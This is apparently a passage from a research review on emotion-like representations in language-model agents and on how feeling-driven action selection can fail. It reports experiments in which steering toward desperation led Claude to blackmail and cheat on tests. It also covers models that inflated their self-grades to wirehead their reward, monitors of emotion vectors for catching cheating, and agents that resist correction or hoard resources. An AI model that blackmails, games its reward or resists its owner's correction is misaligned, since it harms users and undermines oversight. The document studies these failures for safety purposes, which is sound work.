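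A designer can give an agent a lasting mood by storing it outside the language model. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds in which each agent has a valence and an arousal between −1 and 1. Every few seconds, a language model receives these numbers with a description of the agent's personality, recent memories and neighbours. It returns target values and chooses an expression and a way of moving, such as strolling or fleeing. The agent's state then moves halfway to the target. When an agent with a valence of 0.4 hears screaming and gets a target of −0.8, its valence drops to −0.2, and then to −0.5 if the target stays the same.

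Alarm spread outwards from the first alarmed agents because others saw or heard them and appraised the situation as dangerous. No rule in the program copied emotions from one agent to another. The results depended on which language model did the appraising. In this design, mood influences behaviour only because the program shows it to the model again at the next appraisal, so it is more like a note about how the agent feels than a state of the network.

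### Do these states do the work of emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross accept that a system could have emotions without a body, a face or conscious feelings. They argue that it would have to interpret situations flexibly, and that the interpretation would have to reorganise how it processes information. When people are afraid, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster, and they become ready to escape. These changes last until the danger ends.

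They give Claude partial credit on interpretation. They object that Sofroniew and colleagues found one consistent vector for each emotion, whereas brain-imaging studies such as the meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues suggest that human emotions have no consistent signature. They conclude that the vectors look more like the meanings of emotion words than like emotions.

This objection is weaker than it first appears. A vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average direction can exist even if individual cases vary widely. Such a direction is also compatible with flexible appraisal, which concerns what triggers an emotion. The model's response to the party depended on the state of the marriage, and its response to the painkiller on the dose. And if the vectors represented only the meanings of words, steering with them should not have changed how often the model chose blackmail.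 Goldenberg and Gross could still ask for a stricter test of whether the same event produces different emotions when the assistant has different goals.

Their second argument is harder to answer.

| What emotions do in people | Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change which actions are likely | steering changed stated preferences, blackmail and cheating | answered |
| Change the kind of action | strong anger replaced blackmail with exposure | partly answered |
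| Last for an episode | "desperate" rose over repeated failures and then fell, but without a persistent state | partly answered |
| Narrow attention | no measurement of what the model attended to | open |
| Speed up decisions | no measurement of how long the model deliberated | open |

Goldenberg and Gross argue that a language model can't reorganise its processing because it performs a fixed sequence of computations for each token. But processing can change within a fixed structure, as it does in the brain during a fright, when the wiring does not change much. How much weight a model gives to each earlier token depends on its internal activity, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its attention to a threat. A model that reasons in writing can also vary how long it deliberates before it acts.

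An experimenter could partly test whether fear reorganises a model's processing by steering the model with "afraid" while it reads a long document that contains one danger. If fear has this effect, the model should give more weight to the passage about the danger, remember less of the rest and decide in fewer steps.

Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that steering shows a representation affects behaviour, but not that it plays the role of an emotion, which would require coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act. Zare adds that researchers have not systematically tested whether emotion representations stay the same when someone rephrases a text without changing its meaning. If they changed, that would suggest they depend at least partly on style, not only on the situation the text describes.

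### Angry agents in the card game

Sofroniew and colleagues studied single scenarios. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an emotion changes how an agent learns over many choices. It uses the Iowa gambling task, in which players have to discover that the decks with the larger wins lose money overall.

Before the game, each model wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played. When asked to rate the emotion's valence and arousal, the models gave ratings in roughly the right regions. The experimenters then ran the game with GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, using three agent designs that differed in how they remembered and reasoned about earlier rounds.

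In an earlier experiment with people, happy players improved faster at the start than sad ones, but the language models did not show this pattern. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, and random variation between games was larger than any average effect of emotion.

Ho and colleagues looked only at anger and found effects in some combinations of model and agent. With the simplest agent, anger reduced the number of decks that the two Qwen models tried in their first ten draws by about 0.85 standard deviations, but increased it by 0.33 for GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 for Llama. Anger also led Qwen2.5-7B to settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, an effect that would remain significant after correction for dozens of comparisons (p = 0.0003). It led GPT-oss-20b to settle later. Anger had no significant effect on the quality of choices in rounds 21 to 40 in any combination.

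After a bad start, a GPT-oss-20b agent that wrote itself short lessons recovered less in the next 20 rounds when it was angry than when it was neutral, as if the losses had made less impression on it. The pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B and absent in Llama.

There may have been no average effect because the anger faded during the task. If these models resemble Claude, their emotion representations follow whatever is relevant to the current text, and a scene about an insult has little to do with a choice of cards 30 rounds later. Ho and colleagues did not measure internal activity, so they can't tell whether the anger representations faded or persisted without affecting the choices.

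### Small models in seven games

Steering avoids this problem because the experimenter can apply it at every token. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models with anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. The models played seven games from economics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters set these in stories about diplomacy, a war game and ordinary jobs. They used two measures:

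$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{|y_e-y_0|}{R}\right],\qquad \text{aligned drift}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\,(y_e-y_0)}{R}\right]$$

Here *y*₀ is the model's choice without steering, *yₑ* is its choice with emotion *e*, and *R* is the range of possible choices. *d* is 1 if research on people predicts an increase, −1 if it predicts a decrease, and 0 if it predicts neither. Drift measures how much the choices changed, and aligned drift measures how far they changed in the direction predicted for people.

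They also steered the models with random vectors as a control, which changes how to interpret the results. The table shows averages over the 23 models for which they report figures, when the models reasoned in writing before choosing.

| Steering with | Drift | Aligned drift |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors | 0.26 | 0.030 |
| Random vectors | 0.26 | 0.003 |

Emotion vectors changed choices by about a quarter of the possible range, but random vectors changed them slightly more in all 23 models. The size of the effect is therefore not evidence that emotion influenced the choices. Disturbing a small model's activity in almost any way seems to change its choices.

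The direction of the effect is better evidence, since the aligned drift was about ten times as large with emotion vectors. But it was still only 3% of the range, and it came largely from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Several models shifted by 0.3 or more in the expected direction when they played second. The Gemma models changed their choices about as much as the others in most games, but with almost no aligned drift.

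The steering may not have produced the intended emotions. Lin, Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to report their emotion while steering one layer at a time. At a strength of 1, which is within the range used in the games, the models reported anger for 20 of the 88 layers tested, happiness for 3, and fear for none. In the games, the researchers steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a stronger effect, but this test gives little reason to think that steering toward fear made the models frightened.

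The steering shifted choices more in 18 of the 23 models when the model reasoned in writing first. Lin, Du and colleagues suggest that a small bias at the start of the reasoning can grow as the model continues from its own text.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along three scales from −10 to 10 for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find the features for each scale, they gave the model the same task with different emotional labels and looked for the features that changed most.

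Performance on most tasks peaked at moderate settings and was lower at both extremes. The table shows some of the larger changes relative to a neutral setting of 0.

| Task | Setting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, programming and mathematics | arousal +3 | success up 4.7% |
| Resisting harmful requests | valence −3 | risky answers down 52.7% |
| Resisting harmful requests | arousal −3 | risky answers down 21.7% |
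| Multi-step agent tasks | dominance +3 | success up 28.0% |
| Multi-step agent tasks | arousal +3 | success up 16.7% |
| Multi-step agent tasks | valence −3 | success up 16.0% |

The agent had separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out steps. Low valence and low dominance made the agent more likely to reject its own plans, while the module that carried out steps changed least. Emotion therefore mainly affected how the agent judged what to do.

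An inverted U resembles an old finding in psychology, that people perform best at moderate arousal, but it could also appear if strong steering in any direction damages a network. Sun and colleagues tested this on the logic task by steering with randomly chosen features. Performance then varied by 70.9% less overall, so the emotion features had an effect on that task that equally strong random steering did not. They did not use this control on the agent tasks, where the gains were largest. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results also inflates the apparent gains, since one setting will usually come out ahead by luck.

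Sun and colleagues found fewer risky answers when valence or arousal was low, but in the blackmail experiment desperation, a very unpleasant state, made the model behave worse. Arousal may explain the difference, because desperation combines low valence with high arousal, while calm, which reduced blackmail in Claude, is low in arousal. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but simply making a model happier might not make it safer.

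### How human are the effects?

In the blackmail scenario, emotion-like states affect Claude's behavior much as one might expect emotions to affect a person's. Desperation leads it to break rules, rage leads it to throw away its advantage, and nervousness holds it back. In the card game and the economic games, smaller models behave very little like people.

One explanation is that a language model learns about emotions from writing. Many stories describe desperate people who resort to blackmail, but few describe how an angry person draws cards from four decks. If this explanation is right, the effects should resemble those in people where many texts link an emotion to an action, and be unpredictable elsewhere. They might also be more dramatic than in real people, since writers prefer characters who act on their feelings.

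The experiments can't confirm this, because they differ in other ways too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than the models in the games, and Ho and colleagues induced emotions by prompting rather than steering. A better test would steer one capable model on both kinds of task, with random vectors as a control.

### Feeding the signal back to the agent

In all these experiments, the emotion was either already in the model or came from an experimenter. In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads its own emotion vectors and uses them to choose from a library of skills, which are written procedures such as searching for a product or rephrasing a query. Such agents normally choose a skill based on the text of the task and what has happened so far.

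Just before each choice, the program measures how active 27 emotion vectors are in the model. A small network converts the 27 numbers into one of 12 descriptions of an emotional state, with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is at least 0.3, the program adds the description to the prompt, and the model takes it into account when it picks a skill. The program also records the readings during each task and marks steps where they change abruptly as possible problems. The model uses these marks when it rewrites skills that often fail.

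This makes the vectors feelings as this report uses the term, signals available to the agent when it chooses. In Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture, by contrast, no later step used the label "concern".

Lin, Geng and colleagues tested the agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table shows success rates for the agent, several altered versions of it, and Trace2Skill, the best of seven other methods.

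| Model and method | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Trace2Skill | 47.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Emotion2Skill | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| – with the names of the top three emotions instead of a description | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| – with 27 general features of the model's activity instead of emotions | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| – with emotion readings matched to the wrong situations | 24.2% | 7.8% |
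| Qwen3-14B, Trace2Skill | 52.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, Emotion2Skill | 57.0% | 37.0% |

These controls are better than those in most work on emotional reinforcement learning agents. The version with general features had the same number of signals from the same network, so the advantage did not come just from having access to the model's internal signals. The version with mismatched readings had realistic emotions at the wrong times and did worst, so the signal helps only if it reflects what is happening to the agent.

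Two things weaken the result. With the confidence threshold at 0.9, which should exclude most of the emotional descriptions, the agent succeeded in only 41.4% of household tasks and 20.0% of shopping tasks. Trace2Skill did better without any emotional signal. The emotion readings therefore improved an otherwise fairly weak system, and adding them to Trace2Skill would be a more convincing test. Performance also fell by at least 5.5 percentage points at every threshold tested other than 0.3. If Lin, Geng and colleagues chose 0.3 based on performance on the same tasks, some of the advantage over other methods comes from that choice.

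The gains were also uneven. On household tasks that involve looking at an object, Emotion2Skill scored 34 points higher than Trace2Skill with the smaller model and 22 points lower with the larger one. The average gain is more trustworthy than any claim about which tasks benefit from emotion.

Some of the links between emotions and skills make sense. The model tended to search for products when its reading for curiosity was high, and to rephrase its query when its reading for confusion was high. But the readings may not need to be about emotion. The "confusion" reading may just be a good measure of uncertainty, and Lin, Geng and colleagues accept that other signals learned from the model's activity might work equally well.

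### Other models and newer ones

The arrangement of the emotion vectors found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appears in another model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method as closely as possible with Gemma-2-27B, using the same number of stories, again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

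This Gemma model had not been trained as an assistant, so its vectors must come from learning to predict text. This supports Anthropic's view that Claude acquired its vectors the same way. According to Anthropic, later training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors in Sonnet 4.5 more active, and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" ones less active.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence in two smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Arousal depended on who wrote the stories. With stories by Gemma, its correlation peaked at 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.41 in Gemma-4-E4B, but with stories by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. The vectors therefore partly reflect the texts used to find them. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports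 the same two dimensions in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B.

Both Hollowell and van der Ben and colleagues confirmed that other models represent emotions in a similar way, which Sofroniew and colleagues had thought unsurprising. But neither study steered its models or tested whether those representations drive choices. The experiments that did steer other models used different methods and found weaker or less consistent effects.

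For newer Claude models, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic used emotion vectors to assess the model's welfare. According to *Model Welfare*, an outside summary of the card, representations of negative emotion preceded cheating on tests, and the model's stated preferences correlated with its emotion readings. Both findings match those for Sonnet 4.5, but they are correlations, and showing causation would require steering experiments.

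### Watching for desperation

Anthropic proposes measuring emotion vectors while a model is in use. If activation of the "desperate" vector rises sharply, a person or another program could check what the model is about to do. This one signal might warn of many kinds of misbehaviour, including some nobody had anticipated. It could also catch cheating when the model's written reasoning looks calm.

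Monitoring the text alone is easier, because it does not require access to the model's internal activity. Lin, Du and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a model's written reasoning whether emotion had changed its choice, and asked the model to reconsider when the program flagged a change. This reduced the drift only slightly, for example from 0.283 to 0.264 in Llama-3.2-3B. The method would also miss any emotion that did not show in the text.

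The vectors also have a weakness as a monitor, because they track the emotions of everyone in the text. In the blackmail scenario, "desperate" first became active because the executive was desperate. A monitor for a customer service agent would regularly detect desperation in customers. It should therefore measure the vectors where the model writes its own reasoning or begins its reply, although even there the model may be describing someone else's emotions.

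A vector's activation on a single token can also be misleading. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the emotion vectors in Gemma were most active on tokens that carry no concept of their own. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. Averages over a passage would probably be more reliable than peaks.

Even an accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a coding agent cheats on one task in 1,000, and the monitor detects 90% of these cases but flags 5% of honest tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would flag 90 tasks with cheating and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a second automatic check, but not if it stopped the agent's work.

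Anthropic advises against training models not to express desperation, because this might leave the internal state in place and teach the model to conceal it. The company suggests including more examples in pretraining text of people who stay composed under pressure, so that failing a test is less likely to make the model desperate.

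## How can feeling-driven action selection fail?

In the impossible programming tests, Claude's "desperate" vector subsided once the tests passed, although the program was still wrong. An agent that acts to end a bad feeling may do so in whatever way takes the least effort, which may leave its situation unchanged.

### Wireheading

In 1954, Olds and Milner reported that rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains would compulsively stimulate themselves instead of seeking food. Wireheading takes its name from such experiments. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

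They treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that fails to capture what its designer wanted. The delivery robot that collects reward by standing one step from the charger is hacking its reward but not wireheading, because its estimate of the distance is correct. It would be wireheading if it rewired its battery gauge to read 80%. A better reward would stop the robot from loitering, but no reward based on the gauge would stop it from rewiring the gauge.

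Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is the best policy under simple conditions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most *r* per step, which is less than 1. An agent that always tampers gets a total of 1/(1 − γ). One that works for a single step and then does as well as possible gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

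$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r$$

so tampering wins unless the agent can do its job perfectly. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper in every state. A delivery robot with a dead battery can't, so a far-sighted robot would have a reason to keep charging even after it had rewired the gauge.

Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded its answer, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. In a control condition, it gave no grade.

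When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Llama's grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect, so ordinary overconfidence could account for more than half of the gap. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

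These models could set their own reward by writing a number, so ordinary training was almost certain to reinforce writing higher numbers. The experiment shows how easily wireheading can arise, but it isn't evidence that the models planned it.

One remedy is to take the reward from somewhere the agent can't influence, but Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades to affect whether people deploy it. The remedy is also harder to apply to feelings, because a feeling that affects neither choice nor learning can't motivate anything.

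### Judging plans by present values

A designer can also change how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose the robot's charge is 20, and each additional unit, up to a charge of 80, adds 1 to a plan's value. Recharging subtracts 5 for time and effort, and rewiring the gauge subtracts nothing.

| Plan | Charge afterwards | Gauge afterwards | Worth, judged by the gauge | Worth, judged by the charge |
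|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 80 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Rewire the gauge | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 |

A robot that picks the plan with the highest predicted battery reading will rewire the gauge. An observation-utility agent instead uses its current values to judge the outcome it predicts. If it values charge, it has no reason to rewire the gauge, because it predicts that the battery would still be at 20 when the gauge reads 80.

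The same reasoning applies to changes in an agent's values. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent will avoid changing its utility function because it judges the change by the function it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that designers who overlook the possibility of self-modification are likely to give their agents faulty value functions. But an agent that avoids changing its own values may also resist its owner's attempts to correct them.

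An agent that learns its values from reward lies between these designs. It comes to value whatever it had in mind when reward arrived, such as chargers and delivered parcels. If it also has a concept of its own reward signal, it will probably come to place some value on that signal too, which gives it a motive to wirehead. It won't necessarily act on this motive, because it also values chargers and parcels, and it judges plans by its current values, even if it could predict that another plan would bring more reward. Similarly, a person who has never taken cocaine may know that it causes intense pleasure and still not want any.

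This argument rests on a theory of how brains learn. A robot can also still choose an action it is only weakly motivated to take if the alternatives are worse. Suppose the robot gives the gauge reading a weight of one tenth and the real charge nine tenths. Recharging is still worth 55 and rewiring only 6, but if the charger is broken, rewiring is the best plan left. A robot that expected its owner to repair the gauge would also have a reason to prevent the repair, so wireheading could make it dangerous as well as useless.

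More learning would not necessarily help. The robot needs reward to correct its values, but if those values ever matched the reward signal perfectly, it would want the signal whatever its source. In LeCun's design, training cannot change the module that computes discomfort. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed parts can constrain advanced systems, because the adaptable parts will often find ways around them. For example, the robot could feed the module a false battery reading without changing the module itself.

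### Lowering fear by changing a belief

A planner can make the same mistake without tampering with a sensor. In EMA, wishful thinking can lower a robot's fear of a flat battery by making it believe the battery is less likely to die, although the actual risk is unchanged. This belief is attractive only if the robot judges it by the fear it will have afterwards rather than by its present estimate of the risk. EMA uses this form of coping when an agent has little control, which is much the same reason the robot with a broken charger rewires its gauge.

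To prevent this, a designer can let only evidence change the robot's estimates. Fear could still determine which belief the robot checks first, so a frightened robot might test its battery. The robot could also give up a hopeless goal, as long as the time saved was worth more by the standards it held beforehand.

### Agents with badly set signals

A robot that never tampers with its feelings will still choose badly if its designer has set them badly. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this on purpose. The agent learns with PPO and computes six appraisals at each step: relevance to the goal, congruence with it, certainty, novelty, coping potential and anticipation. All six feed into the agent's estimates of value. Coping potential and certainty are

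$$\zeta_{CP}=1-\frac{k}{n+\varepsilon},\qquad \zeta_{C}=1-\frac{H}{1+H}$$

Here *k* is the number of hazards in view, *n* is the total number, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *H* is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is high when the agent is undecided. With one of four hazards in view, coping potential is 0.75. An agent that is equally likely to take each of three actions has a certainty of 0.48, and one that is sure what to do has a certainty of 1.

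To produce anxiety, Prasad subtracted *w*(1 − ζ_CP) from the reward at each step, so the agent lost reward whenever it could see a hazard. For mania, Prasad subtracted *w*ζ_CP instead, so the agent lost reward when hazards were out of sight. Prasad produced the other five patterns by changing the reward or the discount without using the appraisals.

The agents moved through seven kinds of grid world, and at each step they could turn left, turn right or go forward. In the main test of anxiety, a valuable goal lay beyond a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay equally far away in the open. Prasad chose the main measure for each pattern in advance and trained at least ten agents at each setting.

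| Pattern | What Prasad changed | Measure | Ordinary agent | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | penalty for hazards in view | choice of the risky goal | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | penalty for hazards out of view | death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halved each time | checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | cost of moving forward | share of moves that go forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
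| Impulsivity | lower discount factor | choice of a smaller, nearer reward | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Addiction | repeatable bonus on a "drug" square | share of time on the square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | shock on a square along the short route | distance from the square | 2.20 | 5.76 |

The size of the effects varied between worlds. At the strongest setting, the manic agents' death rate was 1.00 in two other worlds and 0.00 in a third. Prasad planned to analyse only agents that solved their task at least half the time. Agents that never moved forward or always died can't have met that standard, so it is unclear how Prasad selected the results for the most severe settings.

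In one control, Prasad shuffled the appraisals behind the anxiety penalty, so the agent lost as much reward as before but at times unrelated to what it could see. The avoidance largely disappeared. This shows that a penalty of the same size isn't enough to make an agent anxious, though an agent can hardly learn to avoid a penalty unrelated to its actions.

Prasad's failed attempts are more useful to a designer. The first version of compulsive checking penalised low certainty, and the agents checked less because they could avoid the penalty by being decisive. The second gave a constant bonus for each return to the checkpoint. Agents ignored a small bonus, but a large one trapped them in an endless loop. The third version halved the bonus with each return, and checking then increased with the setting.

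One bad setting can also hide the effect of another. Manic agents had death rates of 0.70 to 0.82, but none died once Prasad also made them impulsive. Walking into lava takes several steps, and an impulsive agent would not commit to them. Fixing only the impulsivity would therefore make such an agent more dangerous.

### Why correcting the signal may not be enough

Prasad then removed the altered rewards and continued training. Mania, checking and addiction stopped completely. But the five anxious agents chose the risky goal only 20% of the time on average. The reported margin of error is consistent with one agent recovering fully and the other four not at all. An agent that keeps to the safe route can't learn that the penalty is gone.

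Rewarding the agents for entering the corridor failed because they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad therefore penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero, a method modelled on exposure therapy. Afterwards, the agents chose the risky goal 93% of the time. Similarly, if a faulty setting made the delivery robot afraid of a street, its owner might have to correct the setting and then make the robot use the street again.

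Prasad describes the patterns as computational analogies, not clinical equivalents, and has not validated the labels against data from people or animals. The measured behaviors also follow closely from the changes made to the agents. If each step reduces reward by 0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1, an agent more than ten steps away gets more reward by staying still. Calling that agent depressed describes its inactivity but does not establish that it shares a mechanism with depressed people, let alone that it suffers.

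The depression and addiction patterns also appeared in a three-dimensional world, in agents without appraisals. The anxiety pattern did not, because the ordinary agent already avoided the threat every time. So for most of the seven patterns, the study provides more evidence about badly designed rewards than about emotions.

### When feelings and actions reinforce each other

Suppose a near miss raises the delivery robot's arousal, arousal makes it drive faster, and driving faster causes more near misses. Each link might look harmless on its own, but together they could leave the robot alarmed and speeding.

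Mikeda and Goertzel adopt a condition from the MetaMo framework to prevent this. Let *x* and *y* be two possible motivational states, each made up of goals and modulators, and let *F* turn a state into the next one through appraisal and decision. The condition is

$$d(F(x),F(y))\le c\,d(x,y)+\varepsilon,\qquad c<1$$

where *d* is the distance between two states and ε is a small constant. If two copies of the robot start a cycle in different states, they must end it closer together, apart from a small allowance. The table follows two copies whose arousal differs by 10 points at the start, with ε at 0 and the difference multiplied by *c* in every cycle.

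| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference when *c* = 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Difference when *c* = 1.3 | 10 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 37.1 |

When ε is 0, the condition is the one in a classical theorem that Goertzel applies to the stability of goals. By that theorem, *F* leaves exactly one state unchanged, and repeated cycles bring the agent to that state from any starting point. When ε is positive, the condition guarantees only that the copies end up within about ε/(1 − *c*) of each other. If ε is 0.5, that distance is 1.25 points when *c* is 0.6 and 50 points when *c* is 0.99.

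A stable agent can still behave badly. A robot that panics in every situation satisfies the stability condition perfectly, because any two copies become identical after one cycle. Since the state includes goals, copies that start with different goals would also drift towards the same ones. If an owner edited the robot's goals but not *F*, the edit could fade.

Mikeda and Goertzel also limit how far the state can move in one cycle:

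$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,x_t+\alpha\,x_t^{*}$$

Here *x\** is the state that the cycle proposes, and α is between 0 and 1. This rule helps a robot that overcorrects. If a disturbance of +10 would otherwise become −13, an α of 0.2 turns it into 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 13 = 5.4, and the disturbance dies out. But if +10 would become +13, the result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6. The disturbance still grows, though more slowly, so the speeding robot needs a weaker link between arousal and speed.

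Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet connected their scoring rule to this guarantee. Making that connection may be difficult, because a tiny difference in mood can change which action scores highest, and the two actions may have very different results. A designer could at least estimate *c* by running copies of the agent through the same conversation with slightly different starting moods.

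### Are satiable needs safer?

Vamplew and colleagues call the unrestricted maximisation of a single reward inherently dangerous. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving agents several needs with set points instead, and suggests the reward

$$R=-\sum_i w_i\,(h_i^{*}-h_i)^2$$

where *hᵢ* is the level of a need, *hᵢ\** is its set point and *wᵢ* is its weight. With equal weights, a shortfall of 10 in one need costs 100, while shortfalls of 5 in two needs cost 50 together, so the agent has a reason to attend to its most neglected need. Too much of something costs as much as too little. An agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest. Pihlakas adds that it would have little reason to resist new instructions, because it would expect its set points to change.

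A commenter on the post objected that the agent might build a fortress around its paperclips to be slightly more certain that it still had 100. Making the agent lazy would not solve this, since it could copy its own program without the laziness and let the copy do the work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that an agent can better maximise its utility by protecting itself and gathering resources, including other people's. This also applies to the reward above, because an agent rewarded for keeping a need at its set point is still maximising that reward.

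Satiation limits how far the delivery robot will go to secure its charger, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Suppose the robot's battery is full, but each day there is a 1% chance that somebody else is using the charger and the robot's charge ends up 60 below the set point. With a weight of 1, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 60² = 36 a day. If the robot discounts each day by 0.99, barricading the charger is worth 36/(1 − 0.99) = 3,600, even though it needs no charge now. That is also the most it could gain from any defence of the charger, so it would not accept a larger penalty to defend it. A robot built to maximise its stored energy would have no such limit.

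That limit covers only harms the robot cares about. If the barricade carries a penalty of 1,000 for the robot and leaves a wheelchair user stranded, the robot will build it unless the wheelchair user's needs count too. A shorter horizon would also help. With a daily discount of 0.9, the barricade is worth only 360, so the robot leaves the charger open, but it also prepares less for its future needs.

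Pihlakas replied that satiable needs are necessary for safety but not sufficient. Pihlakas argued that a powerful agent should have many objectives, that a fortress would interfere with some of them, and that the agent would be responsible for what its copies did. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but in it Pihlakas concedes much of the objection. Responsibility restrains an agent only if it cares about being held responsible, and other objectives restrain it only if they include whatever the fortress would harm. Another commenter supported the approach for agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves, which seems easier to defend than a general claim of safety.

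A set point also fails if the agent stops keeping to it. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced eight test environments for failures such as maximising a homeostatic objective without limit. In BioBlue, a later set of tests that Pihlakas describes, language models had to keep quantities near their targets over long periods. The models understood the task and often managed it for many steps, but then tended to drift into maximising a single quantity and usually did not recover. This suggests that describing a satiable need to a language model is not enough to give it that need. The result is not evidence against homeostatic agents, because these models had written targets and no built-in needs.
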